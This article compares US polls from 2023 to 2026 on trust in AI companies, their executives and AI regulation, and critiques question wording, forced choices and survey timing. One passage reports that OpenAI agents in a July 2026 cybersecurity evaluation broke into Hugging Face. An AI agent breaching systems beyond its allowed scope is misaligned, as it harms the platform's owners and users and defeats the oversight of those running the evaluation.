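In Gallup's 2026 survey, attitudes to AI worsened more sharply among young adults than in the population as a whole. Among people aged 18 to 29, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. According to Bentley University, 79 percent of this group do not trust businesses on AI, the highest share of any age group. A year earlier, young adults had been about as trusting as everyone else.

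Gallup does not state how many people under 30 answered. If they made up a fifth of each sample, roughly their share of the adult population, the margin of error for a change in this group would be about 7.5 points, so the 10-point fall is probably more than chance. That fall would also account for about 2 points of the 4-point national decline in trust, and the average fall among older adults would be 2.5 points.

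Worry about jobs is a likely reason. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year, and the share who expect it to create jobs fell from 14 to 5 percent. Marco Marabelli, who teaches information systems at Bentley, also blames the electricity and water that data centres use, but the published results include no test of that idea.

Pew's surveys support the finding on young people, although they cover AI in general rather than AI companies. In February 2026, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and over. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that concern among young adults was growing and linked it to jobs.

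### Why Gallup's figure moved and Pew's did not

Much of the disagreement between Pew and Gallup disappears when their results are compared over the same dates. Pew has no result for 2025, when Gallup's figure peaked, so it would have missed a rise followed by a fall. If Gallup's figure moved steadily between surveys, it would have been about 25 percent in August 2024 and 28 percent in February 2026, when Pew did its interviews. Pew's nearest equivalent, the share with at least some confidence in companies, rose from 32 to 33 percent. The margin of error for that change is about 2 points, so it is compatible with the three-point rise estimated from Gallup.

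Different survey dates could also explain why Pew and Gallup found opposite trends among Republicans. Pew found them more confident in companies in early 2026 than in 2024, while Gallup found that their trust fell from 41 to 35 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. Both can be right if Republican trust rose sharply after the 2024 election and then fell partway back. Gallup did report rising trust in every major demographic group in 2025, and Republicans were still the most trusting party group in its 2026 survey.

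The answer scales explain differences in level better than differences in trend. Both pollsters' main figures count answers below "some" as distrust, yet in 2026 Pew's figure was 59 percent and Gallup's was 73 percent. Excluding people who were not sure or gave no answer raises Pew's figure to 63 percent. The remaining ten points could come from Pew's longer list of positive answers, the difference between "confidence" and "trust", or the companies people had in mind. Separating these possible causes would require one survey that asks each question to a different part of the sample.

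Gallup's results may also be more sensitive than Pew's to changes in public mood. The share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2024 to 39 percent in 2026. The share telling Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI was 51 percent in August 2024 and 52 percent in the recent survey that Roser cites.

Neither series can show how the AI security incidents of July 2026 affected trust, because Pew finished its interviews on 23 February and Gallup on 11 May. Pew's *Key finding* (Ludwig 2026), published in December, reported that few Americans have confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's best interests. That question is about leaders and does not mention AI, so it cannot serve as a third point in Pew's series on companies.

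## Polls by the AI Policy Institute and polls about named companies and leaders

Unlike Pew and Gallup, the AI Policy Institute mostly asks who should set the rules for AI companies. Daniel Colson founded the institute in 2023 to campaign for regulation that would prevent AI catastrophes. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute wrote that the field needed an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

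### Trust in executives to regulate AI

The institute's best-known figure on trust comes from its first poll, for which YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023. In that poll, 82 percent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Only 13 percent did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. The poll's announcement gives a margin of error of 3.3 points but only paraphrases the question. It also gives two different figures, 83 and 86 percent, for the share who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

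In the AI Policy Institute's later *AIPI Survey*, dated 3 May and apparently from 2024, 1,053 people responded to a similar statement, "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". Seventy-three percent agreed, 14 percent disagreed and 12 percent were not sure. People's tendency to agree with statements probably inflated the measured distrust, but the effect would have to be very large to reverse the result. If a quarter of those who agreed really held the opposite view, distrust would still lead by 55 to 32 percent. The drop from 82 to 73 percent is weak evidence of growing trust, since the samples differed and the wording may have too.

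Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported the 82 percent under the headline "Americans distrust AI giants". The headline is broader than the result, which covers only trust in executives to regulate AI. In late July 2023, days after the institute's interviews, Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) described Americans as "mixed" on whether they trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly.

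Another campaign group, Demand Progress, avoided the problem of one-sided statements in its *National AI Toplines* (2025). In November 2025, it asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted or distrusted "the technology companies developing AI systems to adequately prioritize safety". Twelve percent trusted them, 70 percent distrusted them and 19 percent were not sure. This question is more relevant than Gallup's question about all businesses because it covers only AI companies, but the sample was opt-in. Distrust was 78 percent among Democrats and 58 percent among Republicans, so the party gap was in the same direction as in Pew's 2026 survey.

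### How forced choices affect the results

The AI Policy Institute's recent polls rely on forced choices, in which respondents pick between two policies or say they are not sure. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and results of a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute recruited them through opt-in web panels and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

| Less government control | Share | More government control | Share |
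|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led safety standards | 24 | Government-led safety standards | 62 |
| Voluntary review before release | 22 | Required review before release | 65 |
| Light-touch oversight | 20 | Formal safety review | 68 |
| Focus on AI opportunity | 19 | Focus on AI safety review | 69 |
| No regulation | 17 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63 |
| No regulation | 8 | Regulatory guardrails | 78 |

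*Percent of likely voters. The rest were not sure.*

Between 8 and 24 percent of the same respondents chose the lighter option, depending on the description. That range comes partly from real differences between the policies and partly from how the institute described them. Under "no regulation", users would be fully responsible for illegal activity and AI developers would face no additional rules. The institute described the guardrails option as preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons or from escaping human control, and mentioned no cost.

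The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that each option was paired with its strongest objection, but the guardrails question contains no such objection. The question about company-led standards is more balanced, because it first gives the argument that AI companies "understand the technology best". Respondents still could not choose an independent body, or a system run jointly by companies and government.

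The alternative a poll offers can change the result more than the wording of the policy. Sixty-three percent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred the same ban to guardrails. Support for keeping new data centres out of the respondent's community fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative changed from unregulated data centres to ones with AI guardrails. The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for the AI ban is mostly opposition to having no rules. By the same reasoning, the 78 percent who favoured guardrails in its polling must include some people who would prefer a lighter rule that the question did not offer.

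Leaving out a middle answer has a similar effect. In its May survey, the institute asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, with no other option, and 83 percent chose slower. In the same survey, only 50 percent agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33 percent disagreed and 17 percent were not sure. The second question describes a more drastic step, so the missing middle answer explains only part of the 33-point difference.

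In a more recent AI Policy Institute poll that offered no competing option, three in four likely voters supported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by President Trump and six AI companies. In June, only 22 percent had preferred voluntary review to required review. Both results can be right, since a person who wants binding rules may still prefer a pledge to nothing. Support for the accord was 88 percent among Republicans and 60 percent among Democrats, a much wider gap than on most of the June questions, probably because of Trump's name.

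### Criticism of the institute's wording

The argument over the institute's methods was fiercest in 2024, during the debate on Senate Bill 1047, a California proposal to impose safety requirements on developers of large AI models. The American Prospect, which called the institute "a pro-regulation polling shop", reported that its polls found 59 percent support for the bill in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent later that month. A poll for the Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the Chamber's question a push poll, one designed to change opinions, and said it described "a made-up bill".

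The institute also chose the arguments that its questions included. In its July poll, it described supporters of the bill as asking for "appropriate safety precautions", and opponents as accusing them of fear mongering and warning of red tape and lost innovation. The AI Policy Institute (2024) reported that 57 percent agreed more with the supporters and 16 percent with the opponents, but only 47 percent said they would vote for the bill.

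The AI Policy Institute responded to its critics by writing a new poll with one of them, Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. Ball helped Colson write the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Their version included the argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. Of 1,018 likely Californian voters interviewed on 13 and 14 September 2024, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

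Ball's participation seems to have helped the opposing side. In the joint poll, 54 percent of respondents agreed more with the supporters' arguments and 28 percent with the opponents'. Agreement with supporters was about the same as in July, but agreement with opponents had risen by 12 points. Better arguments probably persuaded some people who would otherwise have been unsure, although two months of public debate may have done so too. When the poll listed prominent people and organisations on each side, the supporters' lead shrank to 48 percent against 33.

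The institute's second defence is a 2023 validation study, in which YouGov repeated a set of the institute's questions with identical wording and obtained similar results. This is useful evidence about the panels, but it cannot answer a complaint about wording, because both polls would share any bias in the questions.

Critics make similar complaints about other AI polls. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF accused the firm Blue Rose Research of using "leading questions and false choices" in a survey. Of the AI Policy Institute's June questions, the one offering a choice between guardrails and no regulation is the most open to that charge.

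Adding arguments doesn't always change the answers much. In April 2023, YouGov divided respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with an argument in favour and 60 percent with arguments on both sides. This was a proper split-sample test, but it covered only one question and its arguments were much shorter than the institute's.

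### Results from pollsters without a policy campaign

A Fox News poll from late 2025 asked voters who should oversee AI. Twenty-eight percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry was the most popular single answer, but the three government answers add up to 61 percent. In the institute's forced-choice question about company-led standards, 24 percent chose companies and 62 percent chose the federal government. The split between industry and government is about the same in both polls, but Fox's longer list shows that much of the support for government oversight is for state rather than federal control.

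Quinnipiac University, whose polls Roser included in a comparison that left out opt-in surveys, found even more support for safety rules than the institute did. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86 percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Unlike the institute's guardrails question, this one included a drawback. Given four options on the pace of AI development, 30 percent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The total of 77 percent is close to the 72 percent who preferred slower development in the institute's first poll.

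In the same Quinnipiac survey, 3 percent had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had "not so much" and 45 percent had none. The top two answers add up to 24 percent, close to the 27 percent for Gallup's question about businesses, which used almost the same answer scale. Quinnipiac's total is well above the 13 percent who trusted technology executives to regulate AI in 2023, as one would expect from a less demanding question.

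Quinnipiac has also asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Five percent said yes in both April 2025 and March 2026, while the share saying no rose from 37 to 47 percent. The share giving neither answer fell from 58 to 48 percent, so on balance the increase came from people without a firm view. Respondents don't seem to have felt better informed in 2026. In the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45 percent said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, down from 47 percent in 2025.

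These results support the institute's findings that most Americans want outside rules for AI companies and that few trust the companies to regulate themselves. The results give less support to the exact size of the institute's majorities, which depends on the alternatives it chose to offer.

### Polls by and about AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in 2026 and found that 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed. The margin of error is 0.3 points by the formula for a simple random sample, but a large sample does not prevent bias in who answers.

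Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, which makes the low figure more believable. But it also argues publicly for rules on advanced AI, and the result helps that argument. The question, like those on self-regulation, is about power as well as trust.

CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine executives in August 2026, and no more than 35 percent trusted any one of them. People rarely say they trust someone they have never heard of, so a low score can mean that an executive is unknown rather than disliked.

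In July 2026, shortly before the CNBC poll, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A single poll cannot show whether the incident lowered trust in executives. Quinnipiac surveyed people before and after it, in March and September, but only about AI in general. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. The incident may still have damaged OpenAI's reputation.

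Morning Consult's brand ratings show distrust mainly in developed English-speaking countries. The ratings use net trust, which is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Net trust makes countries easy to compare but doesn't show how many people have an opinion. A little-known brand that 15 percent trust and 10 percent distrust scores +5, the same as a famous brand that 50 percent trust and 45 percent distrust.

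Democrats and Republicans have also diverged in their views of individual companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of well-known US companies, the gap between the two parties' ratings of OpenAI grew from 1 to 12 points in two years. Pew's party gap on companies and AI also grew from 1 to 12 points between 2024 and 2026. The matching numbers are a coincidence, because the scales differ, but both surveys show a growing divide. Comparing OpenAI with companies outside AI would help show whether OpenAI itself has become a partisan subject or whether the parties have moved apart on big business in general.

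*How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026), an opinion article for Time, reports Harris data showing that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. Similarly, 74 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll expressed little or no trust in these leaders.

### Amodei's and Ng's explanations of the distrust

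Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes distrust of AI companies to decades of distrust in institutions. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, blames much of it on the AI companies' own talk of danger, which would mean they could have avoided that part.

Polls about government give some support to Amodei's view. A CBS News poll found that most Americans doubt that government policy will ensure the appropriate use of AI, and Pew found less confidence in the government than in companies. People who distrust both probably did not form their opinion of companies only from what AI executives say.

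General distrust cannot explain why Gallup found that Americans trust businesses less with AI than in general, or why Edelman's 2024 edition found their trust in AI companies to be 26 points below their trust in technology companies. The ten-point rise on Quinnipiac's question about representation also happened within a year, too fast for a decades-long decline in trust to be the main cause.

Ng's explanation fits the high level of fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the institute's July 2023 poll, 76 percent believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. By then, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly signed a statement on the risk of extinction, so even this early poll does not measure opinion from before the warnings.

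The timing of Edelman's results counts against Ng, because the whole eight-point fall in the international average probably came before ChatGPT and the executives' best-known warnings. The reasons people gave Edelman for resisting AI also included privacy and poor testing, which people can worry about without believing in catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans worry more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worry more about autonomous AI agents doing harm. This is weaker evidence against Ng, because AI companies have warned about both.

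High levels of both fear and distrust do not show that one caused the other. People who already distrust AI companies may be more likely to believe that the companies' products are dangerous. A pollster could test Ng's explanation more directly by showing a company's warning to a random half of respondents and then asking all of them how much they trust AI companies. Some people might trust a company more for being open about the risks.
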